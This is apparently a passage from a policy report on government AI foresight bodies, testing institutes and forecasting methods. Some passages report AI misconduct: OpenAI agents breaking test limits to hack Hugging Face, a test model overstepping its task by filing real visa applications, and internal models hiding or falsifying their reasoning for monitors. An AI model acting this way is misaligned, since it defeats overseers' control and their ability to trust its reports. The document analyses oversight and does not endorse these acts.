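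The Strategic Futures Group was further from the top. It worked for the National Intelligence Council, the senior analysts who write joint estimates for all the American intelligence agencies. About every four years, the group published *Global Trends*, which looked up to two decades ahead. QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a critic's column, credits past editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration, though naming a possibility is the easiest part of warning.

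In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished the group and dropped the edition it had drafted. The ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accused the group of breaking professional standards for partisan ends and complained that the draft conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities. SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports a different account from former officials, who said the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

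Without the draft, outsiders cannot check whether it met the standards. The official explanation is damaging even if it didn't, because a long-range forecast that never conflicts with current priorities cannot warn of anything. The case also fits poorly with Rovner's model, in which leaders politicise intelligence to borrow its authority, because here a leader had no use for that authority and removed the people who held it. Maria Langan-Riekhof became the group's director in 2019 and later co-wrote the Hoover paper on technological surprise. TVC News' *U.S. DNI Tulsi Gabbard dismisses top intel officials to curb weaponisation* lists her among the officials Gabbard dismissed. Her view that governments need better ways to anticipate surprise is based on experience, but she also has a stake in the question.

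The fact sheet names no successor to carry on the group's long-range work, and the council itself is weaker. DiMolfetta (2026), in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, reported in June that the acting director, Bill Pulte, had removed roughly 50 people from the office within days. The deputy director responsible for the council was among those who left, and Griffin adds that several of its senior staff also left. In November, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend the council analysts while the new director, Jay Clayton, was struggling to find them. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching analysts to keep quiet.

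Congress created the post of director of national intelligence in 2004, after a commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 called for someone who could make the agencies work together. Two decades later, the CIA could still weaken the shared body by declining to send it people.

### Two offices that have lasted

Singapore's defence ministry began using scenarios in the late 1980s. After the discovery of a terrorist network in 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003, the government built a system to scan for early signs of danger. In 2009 it set up the Centre for Strategic Futures, which is now part of the Strategy Group, the team in the Prime Minister's Office that coordinates policy across ministries. The centre's small staff study emerging issues, help prepare national scenarios and train other civil servants in these methods. Peter Ho, who was head of the civil service when the centre opened,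 stayed on as its senior adviser.

This is close to Kendall's ideal, as the people who think about the future sit beside those who make plans. The centre rarely claims credit for particular decisions, and its publications deal mostly with subjects and methods, so an outsider can't tell whether it has prevented mistakes or only run well-attended workshops that left policy unchanged. Its survival is also weak evidence about the merits of its position. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so no incoming government has had the chance to treat the centre as its opponents' office.

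Finland's Committee for the Future has passed that test many times. Parliament set it up in 1993, during a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its seventeen members come from across the parties. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's response. The committee also studies the effects of new technology.

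The committee normally handles no bills, so it has little power to obstruct anyone, which probably helps explain why successive coalitions have left it alone. Its main achievement is a routine in which each prime minister must put a view of the future in writing and the opposition can question it. The routine ensures attention at a fixed time, but a fast trend may need attention before the next report.

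### Accurate forecasts without a customer

From 2010 to 2020 the American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network. People in such a market trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as the group's estimate of its probability. For example, a price of 30 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens implies a 30% chance.

In a 2018 article, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found the market more accurate than the agencies' written analysis. Because the reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, Stastny and Lehner had other analysts read them and supply the probabilities. The psychologist David Mandel replied that it was too soon to draw this conclusion, since those analysts may not have understood the words as the writers meant them, a problem Kent had found in 1951. The market's advantage over the agencies' reports is therefore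 likely, but less certain than its advocates suggest. Outside government, the forecasting tournaments had already shown that pooled estimates do well.

Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to learn why the agencies never made such forecasts a regular part of their reporting. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2023) identifies three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' limited interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do.

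Interviews rely on what people remember and are willing to admit, so they can't establish which barrier mattered most or whether removing one would have been enough. But none of the three barriers concerns accuracy. An agency that has spent weeks agreeing on a judgement gains little from a number that contradicts it, and no official had to respond when the price moved. The market had the first two steps, measurement and forecasting, but no recipient. Better explanation might have fixed the ignorance. The lack of interest in probabilities is harder to fix, though the experience of the 1950s panel suggests that recipients are more interested when they have asked the question themselves.

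### Influence against survival

Two episodes count against the strongest reading of Betts. In 1941 a warning about the atomic bomb stalled with Briggs but moved forward with Bush, under the same president. In 1954 the Air Force rejected an aircraft that Eisenhower approved a few months later, after Land and Killian took the proposal to him. In both cases the route made a difference that the leader's psychology can't explain. Betts could fairly answer that Roosevelt and Eisenhower were receptive, and that a direct route achieves nothing if the leader doesn't want to listen. The Office of Net Assessment's direct route did not help it in 2025.

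The two bodies that existed for less than two years had the clearest effects. Each answered one urgent question for someone who could act on the answer, then disbanded. Permanent offices show weaker effects, but the comparison is unfair to them because a gradual change in how officials think, unlike an order for an aircraft, leaves no paper trail. Tracking a trend also requires measuring the same thing every few months for years, which a temporary panel can't do.

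Closeness to power does not by itself shorten an office's life. Marshall reported to the defence secretary for 41 years, but his office depended on one person's goodwill, and a single memo could close it. OTA had a law, a budget line and a board from both parties, so only a vote of Congress could close it, and Congress voted to do so. Each of the American offices ended when new leaders arrived who saw it as their predecessors' or found its work unwelcome. Finland's committee, in which all parties take part and little power is at stake, has outlasted many changes of government. None of the seven had both the Finnish committee's durability and the panel's influence.

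Seven cases are very few to draw rules from, and they are not a fair sample. Historians remember MAUD and the 1954 panel because their advice led to famous machines, but less successful panels with the same reporting line are easy to forget. In November 1957 another group of outside experts, the Gaither committee, reported to Eisenhower and the National Security Council on the Soviet missile threat. It recommended tens of billions of dollars of extra spending, much of it on fallout shelters. The president and the type of body were the same as in 1954, but the outcome was nearly the reverse. Eisenhower rejected most of the advice, someone leaked the report, and the Soviet missile lead that the committee feared never appeared.

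The cases also differ in too many other ways. Britain was at war in 1941, Singapore has had one ruling party, and Congress and the Pentagon close offices by different means. Any of these differences might explain effects that seem to come from the reporting line. Much of the evidence about influence comes from participants, such as Killian's memoir about advising Eisenhower and the CNAS defence of the Office of Net Assessment, written by a former member of its staff. A better test would start with every foresight unit a group of countries has ever set up, including those that closed unnoticed, and count the decisions in which officials cited their work at the time.

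## What a foresight unit needs to see and who can interpret it

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in Brussels that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it in 2026, and argued that the next budget would have to adapt quickly to such changes. Most foresight units would like to have their forecasts delivered by someone so senior, but she had little evidence to offer. When campaigners asked for it, the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and a review of the scientific literature. In November dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking her to withdraw the statement, which they said rested on public predictions by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia.

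Von der Leyen's forecast about AI approaching human reasoning has held up better than the case made for it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. But von der Leyen had named no test for her forecast, so nobody can score it. The scientists' complaint was also fair, because company heads profit when people expect rapid progress, and by Todd's count they were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic. Company heads had also seen models that the Commission had not, and an official who had only their public remarks could not tell whether they were drawing on inside knowledge or promoting their companies.

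To do better, a government can draw on public data, confidential company data and secret intelligence about foreign programmes.

### Public data

Public data includes papers, test scores, chip sales, building permits and satellite images. It supplies the growth rates that most forecasts start from, and research groups such as Epoch AI and METR have already compiled much of it. Some of it, such as planning applications, exists only because the law requires people to file it, so governments can add to it fairly cheaply. If American data centres had had to report their electricity use, officials would not have needed Berkeley Lab's 2024 study to learn that consumption had been rising for seven years.

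Anyone can also test a model that its developer offers for download, so several of the leading Chinese models are easy to measure. The AI Security Institute in Britain found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap has shrunk from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can treat it as warning time. Once a closed model shows a dangerous skill, anyone will probably be able to download a model with the same skill within months and run it without the developer's safeguards.

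### Confidential company data

Companies know what their unreleased models can do, how large their next training runs will be and how much AI speeds up their own research. Knowing about a planned training run is especially useful to forecasters, because they can use the company's schedule instead of extrapolating from past trends. OpenAI's planners already knew why GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the trend implied, but outsiders had to work it out from the company's chip supply.

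The United States and Britain get this information mainly by asking developers for it. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In September 2025 California adopted a law requiring the largest developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

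The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also demand access to the model to evaluate it. The duty to notify took effect in August 2025, less than three months after von der Leyen's speech. It gives the Commission its own source of information, although the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

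### How far ahead the unreleased models are

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these stronger models safely. The sources are anonymous, and people alarmed by a model are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the gap when it replied, and outsiders can read some of the mathematics that unreleased models have produced.

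Nobody in Mills's report estimates the gap between internal and public models in months, which is the figure forecasters need. Claude Mythos Preview offers a rough guide, because Anthropic disclosed it without putting it on general sale. It was about seven months ahead of the public trend in hacking, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If today's unreleased models have a general lead of three to seven months, and METR's time horizon doubles every four months, the public figure is too low by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.4. On those assumptions, if the best public models can handle tasks of about 40 hours, the best internal ones would handle tasks of roughly 67 to 135 hours.

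This also lowers the triggers. In the earlier example, where laws take two years to pass, the trigger was about 31 hours. If ministers can measure only released models but want the laws in place before any model, released or not, can do a year's work, they should start when released models reach somewhere between 9 and 19 hours.

The estimate is based on one skill and two models that attracted attention because they were so good, so the usual gap may be smaller. The gap could also be growing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said Anthropic may hold models back even if doing so hurts the company. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

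A steady gap does limited harm to a forecast. It moves the public line a few months to the right but leaves its slope unchanged, so the doubling time is still correct. If the gap widens, the slope is wrong as well:

public doubling time = internal doubling time ÷ (1 − g)

Here g is the number of years by which the gap grows each year. If the gap went from three months to nine over one year, g would be 0.5, and a true doubling time of four months would look like eight. An office relying on public test scores would report that AI had slowed down when it had not. If companies stopped releasing new models, the public trend line would go flat.

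Companies could correct this by sharing very little confidential information. For each model it released, a company could tell the government when it first had a model that good internally. An office could then plot internal progress without seeing any weights, code or training methods. The plot would always be a release behind, so it would not replace testing the models that companies are holding back.

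Unreleased models can also do damage before anyone outside the company has tested them. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. An office that tested only released models could not have warned ministers about this incident.

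### Secret intelligence

Intelligence agencies collect information about what foreign governments and companies try to hide, such as smuggled chips, unannounced data centres and models reserved for an army. They do this under laws that permit spying abroad, so the US government may lawfully spy on a laboratory in Beijing but has to ask one in San Francisco for the same kind of information.

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told its AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with other agencies on collecting intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects. NIST (2026) lists tracking AI competition with China among its focus areas. Secret intelligence is likely to add most on inputs that nobody publishes, such as the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld in 1947. It adds less about a company like DeepSeek, which reported its own chip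 numbers, and analysts who prefer secret sources may overlook what such a company has published.

Someone also has to combine the classified information with everything else, and the computing hardware for that is scarce. Mahmood cites US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East. In 2025 it acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work, and its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Pentagon with as much computing power on classified networks. Commercial data centres were installing the same chips by the tens of thousands.

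### The American and British testing bodies

The two best-known government bodies with access to unreleased models are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10–11 million for 2026, plus a loan; $28 million requested for 2027 | About $80 million a year; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
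| Staff | 20–30 in March 2026 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, plus earlier partners | Voluntary, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models | Early access to Claude Mythos Preview, but not submitted Mythos 5.1 |
| Publication | Stopped by August 2026 | Continues |

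In March Mahmood wrote that the American centre had received only $30 million since it was founded and had no regular annual funding. Its funding has since improved slightly. In June *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the centre's 2026 budget at $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, counts about $15 million for 2026 by including part of a government loan. It estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the White House has asked of it. Britain spends close to that amount, which as a share of total government spending would be equivalent to $850 million in the United States.

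Congress had not settled the US centre's 2027 allocation in June. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still put the allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee had approved a bill to put the centre into law, which would make it harder to close by memo.

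On paper, the US government has excellent access to frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced new agreements with three developers and the renegotiation of earlier ones. Developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

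But even when one office has access, other parts of the government may not. The Institute for Progress points out that weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure from cyberattack still could not use it.

The American centre has also lost people and stopped publishing. In April the administration dismissed its director after only days in office. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials, at least a tenth of the staff Mahmood counted, would move to the White House. ABC News reports that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had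 been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicise its findings, while others expect it to bring more prominence and money.

The Treasury gave Britain's AI Security Institute an extra £120 million in October, more than ten times the American centre's yearly allocation (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute also has direct access to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. It wrote to him on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably shows they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham called for an agreement among the G-20 countries in 2027.

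Most of the companies whose models the institute tests are American, however, and it cannot compel them to cooperate. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that in September Anthropic for the first time released a model without submitting it to the institute. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had shown how useful early testing was. A forecaster relying on the institute's tests would have had a gap in the data.

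### People who can interpret the evidence

Testers need skill to find out what a model can do, because its score depends on the software and tools they connect it to and they have to try many set-ups. The Institute for Progress adds that they may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed repeatedly or failed because the question was faulty. Those transcripts are also becoming less trustworthy, as Mills's sources say that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A minister who receives a reassuring test result therefore needs someone who can judge whether the model was cooperating.

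People with that skill are expensive to hire. Ordinary federal salaries in the United States are capped at $195,200, and bonuses cannot take the total above $250,600. Mahmood compares this with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Recruits from industry usually also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Someone who leaves a median industry job for two years at the top ordinary salary gives up about $600,000, not counting the shares.

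Under the Institute for Progress's cost model, the requested increase could pay for more staff or better-paid staff, but hardly both. The model puts the full cost of a technical employee on $195,200 at about $350,000, then adds 10% for other overheads and a further 18% for contractors, grants and computing. On that basis, $11 million pays for about 24 people, which fits Mahmood's count of 20 to 30, and $28 million would pay for about 60. If the centre paid the industry median instead, and overheads rose in proportion, $28 million would pay for only about 24.

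Pay is only one obstacle to recruitment, and some people will accept less. Tech Force, a US government programme that brings technologists into agencies for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Mahmood also proposes a reserve of industry experts who would keep their jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year.

These arrangements suit a team fixing a software problem better than they suit forecasting, because a forecaster on a one-year term will often have left before the forecast comes due, so nobody learns from the result. Getting a security clearance also uses up part of the term, often more than six months for the highest level. Clearances normally go only to American citizens, but Mahmood says that most staff at American AI developers are foreign nationals. Many of the people best able to interpret an unreleased model are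 therefore the hardest to share secret intelligence with.

A small permanent staff could keep the records and forecasts and borrow specialists for particular tests. The permanent staff would still need to know enough to notice when a specialist was wrong, and the American centre has had trouble keeping even a director.

### Dependence on the companies

A unit that forecasts AI progress may depend on the companies it studies for models, staff, computing power and sometimes money. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows how quickly this dependence can grow. The Treasury is putting £100 million into the lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab's job is to detect biological threats, so the arrangement may be a good bargain. Even so, the same government would find it awkward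 to publish a forecast that hurt either company.

People can also create ties to companies. In its letter, the Commons committee objected that Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. The committee asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person withdraw from particular decisions. A secondee who expects to return to a company has a milder version of the same conflict.

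Companies can also influence what a unit sees. They choose which models to submit and when, and how much an invited assessor may publish, as with METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A company might exaggerate progress to investors but play it down to regulators. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money, perhaps out of public spirit, a preference for a friendly tester over a strict regulator, or both.

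Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its confidential training plans could also move its share price. Officials who hold these plans need rules against trading and leaks, and those rules will limit how many colleagues can read the forecast. A unit can reduce this problem by basing its main forecast on public data that anyone may check, then stating separately how much the confidential evidence changed it and in which direction. Readers could then see whether company data always shifted the forecast in the direction the companies prefer.

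### When public data is enough

Governments could have avoided most of the surprises examined so far, including the growth in power demand and DeepSeek's R1, without secret information. The Institute for Progress, which wants the government to have far better access, says the United States was largely unprepared for Mythos despite more than a year of warnings. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies continuously track indicators such as how long AI can work by itself, nearly all of which outsiders can measure. Xavier has not tested the scheme, but it needs trained staff more than privileged access.

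Under the cost-loss rule from the chapter on warnings, confidential data is worth the trouble only if it would change what somebody does. Learning about a model four months early seldom changes decisions about power lines, which take years to build, and construction sites show the size of future training runs about two years ahead. The four months also make little difference to most work on schools, employment and legislation, where the doubling time matters more than the latest score.

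Software defences are different, because companies need months to repair their systems and a lead of three to seven months could be most of the time available. The same applies to an AI's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, if safeguards have to be ready on the day of release. Public data is weakest on how much AI is speeding up AI research, because almost all the evidence is inside the companies. That evidence could change every other forecast. An office with little money would do well to build its routine forecasts from public data and reserve its limited access and few cleared specialists for these three questions.

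## AI foresight bodies that exist or are proposed, and a design drawn from the evidence

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AI systems more advanced than any that existed. Ten months later President Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of a White House task force on AI. The Pentagon group and the task force both consist of senior officials with the power to act, which most older foresight offices lacked, but both rely on others for analysis.

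### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the US annual defence act required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, gives the text. The committee must analyse where AI models and the hardware behind them are heading, and what America's adversaries may do with them. It must also write a policy for adopting and controlling systems that approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at almost any mental task.

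The law names thirteen posts for the committee, including the second-in-command of each of the Pentagon's armed services and the official who runs the Pentagon's budget. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee and must convene it at least every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report and publish the unclassified part by 31 January 2027, but nobody is required to answer the report. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

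A forecast that convinced this committee would hardly need to reach anyone else, because its members control the forces' training, purchases and money. Getting their attention is harder. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that the act gives the committee no staff or budget. They expect busy members to be tempted to send subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. Even a committee that started on time might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

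It is unclear whether the committee has met. By 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed, but this is weak evidence because the Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation or meetings. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has a seat by law. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), submitted to a House subcommittee six weeks after the deadline, describes the department's AI strategy, contracts and computing plans without mentioning the committee. The report due in January should be the first firm public evidence either way.

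Senator Jim Banks has tried to give the committee a clearer task. In a letter reproduced in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he recalled that DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community, and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. He wanted to know how well the Pentagon can predict the capabilities of Chinese models before their release, and which signs, such as power use or chip deliveries, would reveal a secret data centre. These are good questions because events will show whether the answers were right. But the question that started Killian's panel in 1954 came from the president, who could act on the answer.

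The committee's timetable is also slow for its subject. Its only required report is due more than 13 months after the act became law. At the rate METR measured for models since 2023, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow almost ninefold in that time.

### The White House Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which uses his preferred name for AI, on 4 October 2026. It will coordinate federal work on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI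 Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force has no authority in law (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to recommend to the president how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force would commission a study from the president's outside science advisers. They would assess the risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, the risks from biology and other research with military uses, and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them.

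The Force relies on information that companies volunteer. Its first case came from Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Officials processed none of them. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October, and the Force responded that developers must report such incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will build a system to warn the government early of hacks, breaches and other failures.

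Officials can use reports of this kind to learn what has already gone wrong. The reports could show that incidents are becoming more frequent if companies file them consistently for long enough, but they don't show what the next generation of models will do.

The Force has still moved quickly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Few foresight offices have obtained dated commitments from anyone within two months. But these commitments are voluntary, and although companies are expected to respond to the government, no official has to respond to a warning.

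The Force's members disagree about how much to regulate. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have encouraged some oversight, while Michael is wary of anything that slows developers. Michael, who is building the warning system, therefore belongs to the camp that would least welcome many of its warnings. This could weaken the system, but it could also help, because Meyer found that leaders listen more readily to people who share their outlook. Michael's allies would find a warning from him harder to dismiss.

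Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, also told Curi that the work might end with several agencies dividing AI regulation among themselves. That may be sensible for regulation, but it would bring back Schelling's problem of dangers that no one is responsible for, unless one agency also kept track of AI as a whole.

### An intelligence chief who makes policy

Clayton is the director of national intelligence, and his job is to tell the president what the intelligence agencies have found. He now also leads the White House's discussions of technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November he also became acting national cyber director, until the Senate confirms a permanent one (Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). The Force had planned for him to run its working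 group on the companies' voluntary accord jointly with the national cyber director, but he now holds both posts.

Kendall would have seen some merit in this. A warning about AI that reaches Clayton is one step from the president, and the person carrying it knows which decisions are open. The agencies' analysts could also quickly learn what policymakers need.

The arrangement has a drawback when the evidence goes against the policy. If the agencies concluded that voluntary commitments were failing to contain some danger, their conclusion would go to the official who runs those commitments. That official serves under a president who, according to Kupor, has ordered that nothing hold up innovation. By Rovner's account, leaders are most likely to bend analysis when they are publicly committed to a disputed policy. Clayton could pass on such an estimate unchanged, and there is no evidence that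 he has altered or suppressed one. But analysts know who their director's other colleagues are, and some will soften their wording without being asked.

The intelligence side is also the weaker half of his portfolio. The National Intelligence Council lost its long-range group in 2025 and was short of analysts in November 2026. An official with three jobs and few analysts will probably spend most of his time on whichever policy dispute is most urgent.

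### The EU's scientific panel

Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's strictest class. The alert sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company on its behalf. The Act sets no end date for the panel.

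No other body here has such a direct legal route from outside experts to an authority that can restrict a model. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and Article 90 sets no deadline for a reply. The article also doesn't require anyone to publish alerts, so the panel could have sent some that were never made public.

The alerts are also too narrow to cover most of the warnings governments have missed. Each must concern a particular model. The panel could have issued one about Claude Mythos Preview, if that model fell under the Act, but not one warning that AI would strain the electricity grid by 2028.

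### Proposals for new bodies

Mahmood's paper for the America First Policy Institute argues that a small office could have anticipated the power bottleneck, and proposes a frontier analysis unit with a quarterly report. A quarterly schedule suits the subject because a quantity that doubles every six months grows by 41% between editions, enough to show up clearly in most measurements. But a quarterly report that goes to many readers gives no single reader a reason to act, which is why Proctor doesn't count routine publication as an explicit warning.

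Some have also called for an AI risks council that would meet every week. A weekly meeting would settle who is responsible and help in a crisis, but it is a poor way to follow a trend, because the same quantity grows by less than 3% in a week, well within the margin of error of most tests. Members would tend to focus on the latest incident, as the CIA's analysts did in the 1940s.

The most detailed proposal is an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the Pentagon. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed it in June as an addition to the next defence act. The Pentagon's AI chief would define tiers of advanced AI, run exercises on how it could cause a crisis, and find gaps in the department's legal powers. A new analytic cell, with access to classified reports from the CIA and other agencies, would track the AI progress of China and other adversaries and write a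 classified assessment at least once a year.

Harrigan's amendment is unusually attentive to how the findings would be used. Every general and admiral would take a course on AI, including where the technology is heading, which might make them more receptive to the findings. Within a year, the AI chief would also need a plan for including the findings in the military's contingency plans. At least half the technical staff would need graduate training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and staff would spend at least 90 days at a time in AI companies. The amendment has no end date.

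Its yearly reports to Congress would have to explain every benchmark the office had missed, but these benchmarks would measure whether the office did its work, not whether its forecasts came true. The cell would also look mainly abroad, so it might have noticed DeepSeek's progress, but American electricity demand would have been outside its remit.

Three recent bills take another approach. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. That would largely close the gap between what companies and officials know. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a quantity that doubles every six months grows eightfold in that time. A regulator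 would also be an awkward place to put forecasters, because alarming forecasts would strengthen the case for the regulator's own powers.

### How the bodies compare

The table marks each body on the five steps from trend to decision. The marks are judgements about what each body's rules allow, or would allow if a government adopted the proposal as written.

| Body | Measure | Forecast | Deliver | Be believed | Lead to action |
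|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | Weak: no staff of its own | Partial: one report | Strong: members are the deciders | Unknown: no public sign of a meeting | Partial: power, but no duty to respond |
| Super Intelligence Force | Partial: voluntary incident reports | Weak: asks outside advisers | Strong: reports to the president | Partial: members divided | Partial: voluntary commitments |
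| EU scientific panel | Partial: data through the Commission | Weak: alerts on single models | Strong: route set by law | Unknown | Partial: Commission may act |
| Institute's analysis unit | Strong | Strong | Partial: quarterly report | Weak | Weak |
| AGI Preparedness Initiative | Partial: mostly foreign AI | Partial: yearly assessments | Partial: reports to Congress | Partial: courses and exercises | Partial: changes to military plans |
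| Weekly risks council | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial |

No body is strong at both delivery and forecasting, and the only one strong at forecasting has no assured reader. A government could combine these strengths by attaching a unit like Mahmood's to a recipient like the Force. That would not fix the weakness in the last column, where no body scores well because none requires a response to its warnings from an official with the power to act.

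### A design

The following unit tries to fill that gap. A law creates a permanent office of about fifteen people, which would cost about $7 million a year based on the American testing centre's estimates. The office gathers other people's measurements, publishes forecasts with probabilities every quarter, and publishes its score on each forecast when it comes due. A few times a year, when a forecast means someone must decide something soon, the office sends a warning to one named senior official. The warning sets out the options, what they cost and when each will be too late.

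The official must reply in writing by a deadline and must act, reject the warning, or wait for a named date or piece of evidence. A legislative committee receives the warning and the reply, or the warning alone if the deadline passes without one.

The deadline should depend on the trend. The longest delay that keeps growth below a factor f is

delay = T × log₂ f

where T is the doubling time. If a government can tolerate growth of about 20% while it makes up its mind, the official gets roughly a quarter of a doubling time. That is six weeks when a quantity doubles every six months, and a month when it doubles every four. The 90 days that American law gives the transport secretary to answer crash investigators would allow growth of 41% in the first case and 68% in the second.

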